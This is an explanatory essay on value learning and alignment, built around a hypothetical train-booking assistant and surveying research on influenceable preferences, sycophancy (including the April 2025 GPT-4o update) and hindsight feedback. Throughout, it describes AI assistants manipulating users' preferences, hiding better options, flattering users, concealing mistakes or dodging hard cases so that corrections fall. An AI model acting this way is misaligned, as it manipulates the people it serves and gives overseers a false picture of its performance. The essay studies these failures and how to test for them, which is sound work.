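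Marklund and colleagues also prove that constraining the agent can help. Under a mild condition, no matter how little information the designers provide, some combination of objective and degree of constraint lets the agent do better than the harmless random policy. The proof doesn't show how tight the constraint should be, or guarantee more than a tiny improvement.

They suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences could reduce the risk with less loss of capability. People could respond to what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could find evidence of their wishes in its surroundings. None of their theorems covers such an agent, so whether it would be safe is unknown. A correction would help only if it arrived before the agent did something irreversible.

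### What the remedies cost

The train example allows a rough comparison of the remedies. The table gives the expected true value of the journey the assistant books.

| What the assistant does | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Books the top-scoring journey of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| Searches only 10 journeys | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Averages four value models with independent errors, then searches 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.006 |
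| Has the passenger accurately rate the top 10 of 1,000, then books her favourite | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Limiting the search is easy and requires nothing from the passenger, but the assistant never considers some good journeys, which loses 1.2 in value in the first column. Whether the limit is worth that loss depends on how common large errors are, which the company may not know. Meta's 65 per cent limit is a version of this remedy, and the team found it only after a release had failed.

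Penalising departure from a trusted policy worked like stopping early in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Divergence is also a poor measure of danger, because a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal. The penalty also keeps the agent close to the trusted policy even where that policy is mediocre.

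An ensemble of reward models lets the agent keep searching widely, but every model has to score every output during training. Averaging the scores works well against independent normal errors but does nothing against Cauchy errors, because one huge error can dominate the average. Using only the lowest score gives more protection, since a bad option then scores well only if every model overrates it. Wolf and colleagues tried both methods. Averaging was no better than using the latest model alone when the reward models were small, but with larger ones both methods came close to the results of training on all the preferences. Models trained on the same misleading ratings will share the same errors, and combining their scores will not remove them.

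Fresh feedback does best in both columns, but it takes up people's time and helps only if their ratings are accurate. Training on all the feedback so far, the best method in Wolf and colleagues' tests, takes more computation each round as the data accumulates. It also makes the assistant slower to detect a change in the passenger's values. Those tests couldn't show this delay because the gold model stayed fixed.

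## Learning values that change, including through the agent's influence

An assistant with a perfect value model and honest feedback can still face a choice that the feedback doesn't settle. A passenger's values may change over the months it works for her, perhaps partly because of its own bookings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Both requests express her preferences, so an instruction to match her preferences doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

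An agent that keeps its estimate up to date will favor the later Alice's values. That seems reasonable if she changed her mind for reasons of her own. But suppose the assistant learned in training that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health than when it keeps encouraging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. The later Alice approves of what it did, even though it would have horrified the earlier Alice.

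An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can still change the values themselves.

### One year, judged by two sets of preferences

Suppose the train assistant plans four quarters of a year. It can leave the passenger's tastes alone and book the mixture of trains she likes, which is worth 5 a quarter to her. Or it can stop showing her the faster trains. The first quarter is then worth 0 to her, but she grows fond of slow trains, and each later quarter is worth 10 by her new preferences but only 1 by her original ones. With her new preferences, she would rate a quarter of the old mixture at 2.

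| | By her original preferences | By her new preferences | Each quarter by the preferences she has then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her tastes alone | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 20 |
| Hide the faster trains | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 |

The assistant should hide the faster trains if it judges each quarter by the preferences she has at the time, but it should leave her alone if it judges the whole year by her original preferences.

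Most people would probably prefer the second answer, but the same numbers can also fit a change she would welcome. Suppose she avoids the fast line because it crosses a high viaduct that frightens her, and the assistant encourages her to use it anyway. She hates the first quarter, then loses her fear and enjoys the view. Her original preferences rule out this encouragement just as firmly, although she may be glad of the change for the rest of her life.

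Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with the same mathematical structure. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which he wants to see more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, after which she wants more nudges. Many people would object to the influence on Bob but accept the influence on Diana, yet a formula based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

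The total of 30 also assumes that one point means as much to her after the change as before, which the assistant may be unable to check. If each later point were worth only 0.6 of an earlier one, hiding the trains would total 18 and leaving her alone would be better. The assistant can't learn this from her choices, because they don't separate the scale of her rewards from *β*. Asking her doesn't settle it either. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the original Bob could exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories to prevent the change, and the later Bob could exaggerate his enjoyment in return.

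### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll's team describe such cases with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. A standard Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities for the next state and one reward function. The dynamic version replaces that single reward function with a family of them, *R*_θ, one for each value of a parameter *θ* that can change over time. At each step, the agent's action affects both the world and *θ*:

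P(next state, next *θ* | current state, current *θ*, action).

*θ* stands for everything about the person that affects how she rates an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current reward-learning methods don't separate preferences from those other influences.

The designer must then choose a rule *U* that scores a whole course of events, and this determines whose judgement counts. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the choice is easy. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous", as with the train passenger, whose original and new preferences favour different plans.

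Making *θ* part of the state and using one reward function that depends on it doesn't avoid the problem. Under the usual reading, *θ* at each moment scores that moment, which already favours hiding the trains. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has chosen *U*, a single fixed reward function over complete histories can express it. Changing preferences are therefore compatible with the idea of a true reward, though the theorem doesn't help anyone find it.

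Deciding whether an agent influenced someone requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. One approach compares each policy with an inaction policy, in which the agent does nothing. The agent influences the person if her preferences are likely to develop differently than they would under inaction. This definition covers both accidental influence and deliberate steering. It is hard to apply to an assistant that someone relies on, since a booking assistant that does nothing leaves her without a ticket.

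### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules a designer might choose. One of them, ParetoUD, combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", which means the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have.

| Notion | What the agent maximises | Influence it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's reward, by her preferences at that step | Any that pays off within the planning period | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
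| Final reward | The reward of all steps, by her preferences at the end | Any that leaves her approving | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The reward of all steps, by her preferences at the start | Any that serves those preferences | It can lock her into them or make her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's reward, by the preferences she would probably have had by then without the agent | Any that serves those preferences | The agent can't aim to improve on her natural development, and may still push her away from it |
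| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which her preferences develop as they would without the agent | None | Inaction may be the only choice |
| Myopic reward | The next step's reward, by her present preferences | Any that pays off at once | The agent ignores later harm and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | The reward of all steps, by one reward function the designers consider correct | Any that serves that function | Someone has to choose the function, and serving it may move her away from it |
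| ParetoUD | Reward by all her possible preferences at once, so that no other permitted policy is better by some of them and worse by none | Only what all her possible preferences rate at least as well as inaction | Inaction may be the only choice |

In the train example, real-time and final reward both favour hiding the faster trains. Privileged reward favours whichever preferences the designers picked. If she would have kept her original preferences without the assistant, the other five favour leaving her alone. Of the eight, only privileged reward can distinguish hiding trains from helping her over the viaduct, and only if the designers pick a different reward function for each case.

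Under simplifying assumptions, several of these notions resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Standard RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. This creates an incentive for the model to gain their approval by flattering them or hiding information.

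An agent that maximises initial reward can still have a reason to influence people, even though changing their preferences can't change the score directly. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. An agent that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his new preferences give that life a reward of −10 per step.

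The opposite problem is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, a system that optimises this initial reward has an incentive to keep him that way. If he recovered by chance, the system would try to change him back. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because Bob will ask to stay as he is.

Another example uses a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The person starts out enjoying only the plate deliveries, but she comes to enjoy whichever job she does. The robot can therefore change what she enjoys without saying anything, by influencing which job she does. With real-time reward, it has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions, since someone who likes onions has three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. With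 initial reward, it has a reason to keep her away from the onions so she never starts to like them, even if having her move them would raise the team's score.

ParetoUD rules out any policy that is worse than inaction for some version of the person, but in four of the paper's five main worked examples, inaction is the best it allows. For the news recommender, showing ordinary news counts as inaction. In the fifth example, a man drinks less water than he wants to, and an assistant can make him drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD permits the assistant to cause moderate anxiety, a result that Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess.

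These examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show that it fails often. The agent in them is also assumed to know every reward function a person could have and how her preferences would change, so the difficulty would remain even if value learning worked perfectly. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so.

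### Short and long planning horizons

An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others have found cases where influence disappears when the horizon is longer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

- The agent can discover influence that takes many steps to carry out.
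- Influence with an early cost has more time to pay off.
- The agent takes into account later costs of influence that a shorter horizon would hide.

The train example shows the second effect. With real-time reward over *H* quarters, leaving her alone is worth 5*H* and hiding the trains is worth 10(*H* − 1). An assistant that plans one quarter ahead therefore leaves her alone. The two plans are worth the same over two quarters, and hiding the trains is worth more over three or more.

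The paper proves a general version of this result for cases in which the person's preferences can change only once, permanently and predictably. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, then influencing the person is the best policy under real-time reward when the horizon is long enough. Here those averages are 10 and 5. The theorem holds whether or not the person would have agreed to the change.

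Clickbait is an example of the third effect. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A system that plans one step ahead uses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let the system discover ways to make people addicted that a one-step planner would never find.

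The effect of the horizon can reverse more than once. In one constructed example, the agent can't influence the person at a horizon of 1. It gains nothing from influencing them at horizons of 2 to 5, benefits at 6 to 15, and again gains nothing at 16 or more. A company that found no incentive to influence people at a horizon of 5 could therefore create one by extending the horizon to 6.

### Filtering out actions that make people easier to please

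A designer can also filter actions using Hibbard's idea of judging future outcomes by people's present values. For each action, the assistant predicts the journeys that would follow and scores them twice, once by her present preferences and once by those the action would give her. If the second score is higher because she has become easier to please, the filter removes the action. After the assistant hides the faster trains, the journeys in the last three quarters score 3 by her original preferences and 30 by her new ones. Both scores cover the same journeys, so the extra 27 points come entirely from the change in her preferences.

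This filter would also stop the assistant from helping her over the viaduct. It would allow influence that makes people harder to please, such as pushing the reluctant poet into a life he dislikes. It also requires a common scale for her present and future scores, which can't be inferred from her choices. The filter could still be useful for flagging plans that need the passenger's approval, since she can tell the difference between hidden trains and help with a fear of heights.

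### When interaction creates the preference

All eight notions treat a person as having a definite set of preferences at each moment. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form preferences as they act, use tools and answer questions. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. Other studies found that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it.

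A passenger may also want several incompatible things at once. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The passenger may want a comfortable seat this morning, to spend less this month, to be someone who doesn't waste money, and to have more time with her family. Judging by her current preferences doesn't settle which of these should count.

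This challenges the idea of protecting her answers from influence. If she has never thought about how much comfort is worth, she may form a preference for saving when asked on a Sunday evening while she pays her bills, and a different preference when asked in plain words at noon. Neither question distorts her preference, because she didn't have one yet. An assistant that always asks at noon can't pick the time to suit itself, but its designers have still influenced what she will come to want.

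Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as controlling how AI systems change people. Their agent tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It limits conflict among her wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** It limits how dissatisfied she would be, looking back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** It limits how far her preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
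- **Epistemic integrity.** It doesn't increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

They write bounded influence as

gap at time *t* = distance between the expected *θ* under the agent's policy and the expected *θ* under the baseline.

The gaps over the whole period must add up to no more than a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed *δ*. Suppose her weight on cheapness would stay at 0.40 under the baseline, but rises to 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 over four quarters with the assistant. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50. If *B* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.25, this influence is within both limits, so the assistant is allowed to have it.

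The formula has two weaknesses. The paper presents the limit on single gaps as a limit on speed, but her weight can still jump by the full *δ* in one quarter if the total stays within budget. And because the formula compares expected values, a policy that is equally likely to raise or lower her weight by 0.2 has a gap of zero. Designers could fix both by limiting the change from one step to the next and comparing whole distributions. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch and leave such details open.

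Choosing the baseline is harder. After a year without faster trains, the passenger may look back and approve, so reflective endorsement alone wouldn't stop the assistant from hiding them. Bounded influence could stop it, but with a baseline of no intervention it would also restrict help with the viaduct. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might instead use a human tutor as its baseline, and acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, but their own method avoids that problem only if someone chooses the baseline and limits well.

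A defender of value learning can reply that this agent still has something to learn. Kanwal and Tran define a person's true experienced well-being over the whole course of events. The agent can't observe this well-being, so it has to estimate it from the person's behaviour, feedback and language. But this target includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, and feedback alone can't determine how to weight them.

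The evidence is also consistent with some preferences being firm enough to learn. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A passenger who has missed two tight connections will probably object to a third, however the assistant words its question. The methods of the earlier sections still make sense for such preferences. When she has no settled view, the assistant should predict how its own question will affect her and avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, such as an annual ticket for slow trains.

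### When values have no common measure

Estimating a hidden true reward makes sense only if one exists. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that one does, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. A reward function ranks any two outcomes or scores them equally. If Berlin was right, some pairs of outcomes are neither ranked nor equal, so there are no correct weights for these values to estimate.

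Suppose the passenger can travel on Saturday to see her sick father or to speak at a friend's wedding as she promised. She can't say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, a £5 discount on one ticket would decide the matter, but it doesn't, so they aren't equal either. The noisily rational formula can't represent this. It would give the two journeys similar scores, or treat her hesitation as a sign that she chooses unreliably.

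The objection still applies to assistance games. As Spizzirri points out, the agent can be unsure which reward function the person has, but it must assume she has one. Another approach keeps several goals separate and discards only the options that are worse than another option for every goal. The agent must still choose among the rest by weighing the goals against each other, picking arbitrarily, or asking a person.

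Spizzirri also considers an agent that keeps updating its values, and calls this "the right direction". But retraining replaces one fixed target with a newer one, and even an agent that learns continuously usually keeps the same kind of objective and the same concepts. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant learns to get people's approval before it acts, then builds so much emotional rapport that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant's concept of consent doesn't distinguish approval from free choice, so more approvals won't teach it the difference. The train assistant had a similar problem. It had no feature for late arrivals, so it mistook the passenger's dislike of them for a lower weight on price.

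One reply to the claim about ranking is the point in Hibbard's book that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive, meaning that they rank every pair of outcomes without going in circles. Preferences that lack these properties may not pick out a best option, but the agent still has to act. This explains why an agent needs some way to choose, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking belongs to the person the agent serves.

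A better reply is for the agent to keep a range of acceptable weightings, act when they all lead to the same choice, and otherwise leave the choice to her. Spizzirri objects that asking people about each decision doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for the paper's example, a content moderation system that must balance free expression against safety in a huge number of cases affecting people who disagree. It matters much less for a passenger who faces a choice like the one that Saturday a few times a year.

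The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title may suggest. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited, monitored tools and doesn't claim to prove that every fixed method must fail. Spizzirri proposes a system whose concepts and goals both develop through contact with people. This system would also have to choose between her father and the wedding, and Spizzirri expects it to settle conflicts case by case and remain open to revision. A value learner could do that too if it could add new concepts. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build the proposed system, and acknowledges that its values might drift or that people might manipulate it.

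### Norms for a role instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A good human travel agent shows a client the relevant trains and discloses any commission, but she doesn't try to satisfy every preference the client has. For example, she refuses to claim a disability discount for someone who isn't entitled to it.

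This approach can distinguish the two train cases that the eight notions treat alike. A rule against concealing relevant options forbids hiding the faster trains, even if the passenger would come to love slow ones. A rule that allows encouragement with consent permits help with the viaduct. The rules concern how the assistant treats her along the way, so it doesn't have to compare the scores of her earlier and later selves.

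One reply is that reward functions can express norms. Carroll and colleagues note that they can encode any desired behaviour if they can depend on the whole history of events, so a designer could penalise any history in which the assistant hid a train. That is correct, but it only means that a reward function could record a norm people had already agreed on. The value learner's more useful reply is that the assistant still has to learn about her to follow the norms. To show her the relevant trains, it needs to know whether she cares more about the fare or about arriving before midnight.

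Systems can also change the norms that govern them. If every booking service hid the faster trains, passengers might come to regard that as normal and agree to a weaker rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole group, which would raise the same question of whether earlier or later standards should count. Still, an agreed rule has a practical advantage over a private estimate of one passenger's tastes, because regulators, competitors and other passengers can check whether the company is following it.

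## Testing whether the agent has learned what people value

The company can check on its train assistant most easily by counting how often the passenger corrects it. In the earlier example, her corrections fell from 16 in 40 bookings to 4. They would fall if the assistant had learned what she values, but also if it hid its mistakes or avoided hard journeys, or if she gave up objecting or changed her tastes.

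### What a falling count can mean

The company can start by auditing ten of the next 40 journeys, picked at random and without the assistant's knowledge. For each one, the company shows her every train with its fare and asks her to choose before she sees the assistant's booking. If the assistant still gets 20 of the 40 wrong, the chance of finding two errors or fewer in the audit is about 3 per cent. If it gets only 5 wrong, the chance is 91 per cent. Ten careful answers are therefore usually enough to tell whether the bookings have improved.

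If the audit finds many errors, the company should look at what the user saw when she accepted the bad bookings. If the assistant listed only the three cheapest trains, or sent the itinerary after free cancellation had ended, it hid its mistakes or made them harder to fix. If the better train was on her screen and she could have switched with one tap, she has probably given up correcting the assistant, which the company can check by asking her.

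An assistant can avoid hard journeys by handing them back to her to book. The corrections then come only from routes where one train is both cheaper and more comfortable, and the assistant would pick that train whatever weight it gave to cheapness. To detect this, the company can count the journeys it hands back and have it name a train for each of the original 40.

A low error rate doesn't prove the assistant has learned, because the passenger's tastes may have moved towards its estimate. In that case, the value model will have hardly changed since the first 40 journeys. To find out whether the assistant caused the change in her tastes, the company needs to compare her with passengers the assistant hasn't served.

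### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after relying on users' approval in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is about that update. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it should correct them.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

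An invented example shows how such a signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share *t* of the total reward, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − *t*) + 0.9*t* > 0.8(1 − *t*) + 0.5*t*,

which is when *t* is more than a third. At 20 per cent the honest answer still wins, so a developer could add the signal, see no harm, and then cross the threshold with another small change.

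Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which include checks of a model's behaviour on set tasks, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to release the model based on the good results, despite the testers' unease.

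The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had said that the company "focused too much on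 short-term feedback". Neither account gives measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish known limitations with each update. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

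### Sycophancy in later models

A test for sycophancy should not penalise a model for agreeing with users who are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) count a response as a failure only if it goes along with a claim that needs correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 test messages, each for a particular invented user. A language model graded the responses and agreed with the majority of three human graders on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

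They first looked for the source of the problem in three sets of human judgements. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

Results for users who were wrong varied by dataset. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. A reward model may therefore learn to treat agreement differently depending on who gives the feedback and what they think their task is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training models on the datasets.

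The paper's results on personalisation are directly relevant to agents that keep notes about a user. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference.

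A value model can therefore help an agent work out what a person would like to hear as well as what she values, which is consistent with OpenAI's remark about memory. But the users were synthetic and the researchers designed the messages to invite agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to four recent models through their public apps and through developer interfaces, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. This suggests that a company should test the product its customers use.

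In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined whether users' ratings would reveal that an assistant was sycophantic. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions, and challenged each one repeatedly on factual questions. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions, 44.7 per cent for a gently agreeable version and 8.7 per cent for one told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. On neutral questions, all four did about equally well.

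Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one version. They rated the accurate version lower for respect than the most agreeable version (an average of 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47) and were less satisfied with it. The most agreeable version had given up almost all its correct answers under pressure, but its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the unmodified model. In a separate study of 198 people writing emails, the four versions led to final drafts of similar quality.

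A company that chose the version with the highest ratings would have rejected the most accurate one. The ratings came from discussions of opinion and the accuracy scores from factual questions, so the result doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits.

### Judging after the consequences

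Ratings may be more informative if people give them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice at once has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort her prediction. They distinguish two quantities:

foresight value = expected value of the outcome, given what she believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected value of the outcome, given what a separate model of the world predicts.

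Suppose a cheap journey with a tight connection is worth 8 to the train passenger if she makes the connection and 0 if she doesn't. The real chance of making it is 60 per cent, but the assistant convinces her it is 95 per cent. The foresight value, using her estimate, is 7.6, and the hindsight value, using the real chance, is 4.8. The direct train is worth 6.4, so her immediate rating favours the wrong journey. Reassuring her raises the foresight value but not the hindsight value, as long as the model of the world doesn't take the conversation into account.

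Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation trains a chatbot on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and chooses one of three products or none. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has the resolution she needs. The customer judges the chatbot only after this step. The outcomes are simulated because waiting for real purchases to go wrong would be slow and could hurt people.

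The researchers scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. In simulation, a small model trained on immediate ratings ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and the true utility was 0.18.

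Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
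| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written chatbot replies, and nobody spent their own money, but the differences after the outcome were large.

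Liang and colleagues also prove that waiting longer makes comparisons more accurate. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each counts *γ* times as much as the one before, then judging after *N* further steps misstates the difference between two courses of action by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) ÷ (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

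Hindsight about a purchase doesn't show the customer which alternatives she missed. In one reported failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 and didn't mention another at $770 that also had them. The customer got what she had asked for, so she couldn't tell from the outcome that the chatbot had left out a cheaper option. A train assistant that hides faster trains would also pass, unless the company shows the passenger the other trains before she rates the journey. She also rates it by the preferences she has at that point, so her rating won't show whether the assistant has changed them.

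### Held-out choices and planted changes

A company could combine these lessons in a test of the train assistant. It would first collect choices from the passenger and keep them out of the assistant's training. She picks between pairs of trains without seeing the assistant's ranking, and the company checks how many of her picks the value model predicts. The company should decide which pairs to show her and when. If the assistant made those decisions and had a riggable learning process, it could influence the test as well as its training.

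The score needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the score of a model that uses the average passenger's weight, since an assistant that does no better has learned nothing about her in particular. The upper one depends on how consistent she is. Suppose that she picks the train she prefers with probability *p*, and that her slips are independent. If the company asks the same questions again a few weeks later, the share of answers that match should be

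*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If 68 per cent match, *p* is 0.8, and even a perfect value model would predict only 80 per cent of her choices. Twenty pairs give a rough estimate of *p*, with a standard error of about 9 points.

The company then introduces a change of preference. Changing a real passenger's tastes for a test would be wrong, so it can recruit testers who book according to a written description and replace the description halfway through. The four-phase test with simulated households and shoppers followed this plan. The company counts how many corrections the assistant needs before its bookings fit the new description, and checks that it still follows the preferences that didn't change.

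Some testers should have a reason to choose differently for a while even though their values stay the same. One might have a heavy suitcase for a day. Another might start accepting journeys with a change of train after learning that the assistant has become better at rebooking missed connections. This second case tests for the effect of beliefs that Dandekar and colleagues found. In both cases, the assistant's estimate of the tester's values should stay the same.

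### Cases where the pleasing answer is wrong

The company also needs to test whether the assistant serves the passenger or only pleases her. It can write pairs of messages in which she says, with equal confidence, that a connection leaves plenty of time. She is right in one message, but in the other she is describing a connection that most people miss. An assistant that always agrees gets half of these messages right, and so does one that always objects, so the company should report accuracy on each kind of message separately.

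The test should run each pair with and without the passenger's stored profile. If the assistant corrects her only when the profile is missing, the profile is making it more sycophantic, as it did for the models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

### People the agent has not influenced

To measure the assistant's influence, the company can assign new passengers at random either to use it or to book for themselves from a full list of trains. It then tests both groups' preferences at the start and after a year:

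estimated influence = average change with the assistant − average change without it.

Suppose that the average weight on cheapness rises from 0.40 to 0.55 among passengers with the assistant and from 0.40 to 0.47 among the others, perhaps because rents have gone up. The assistant's estimated influence is the difference between the two rises, 0.08. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 people in each group give a standard error of 0.014, which is small enough to detect that effect. Because the estimate is an average, it can't show whether the assistant changed a particular passenger. If the assistant pushes some people up and others down, the changes could also cancel out, and the company would miss them unless it compared the spread of changes too.

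Naveed and Fain randomly assigned people to versions of an assistant and measured their opinions before and after each discussion. People changed their rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But everyone talked to the assistant, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds without it.

### Letting the person read the value model

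The last part of the test is to show the passenger what the assistant believes about her and let her correct it. This is the most direct way to find a missing feature. If the assistant says she seems to care less about price than she used to, she can reply that she just doesn't want to arrive after midnight.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a dialogue of this kind. In their main study, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched an agent gather apples on a small grid where each of four agents owned an orchard. The system worked as follows:

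1. It picked a few clips that differed as much as possible, and the person explained whether the agent was respectful in each.
2. A language model stated which features she seemed to be judging by, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others she could consider.
3. She said whether the guess was right, and could explain the clips again if she had changed her mind.
4. The system asked about the new clip it was least sure of. It measured uncertainty as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful".

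A language model then read the whole dialogue and served as her value model. Nine other people went through the same process for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The researchers tested every model on 20 held-out cases per person.

| Value model | Accuracy, respectful behaviour | Accuracy, driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Built without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
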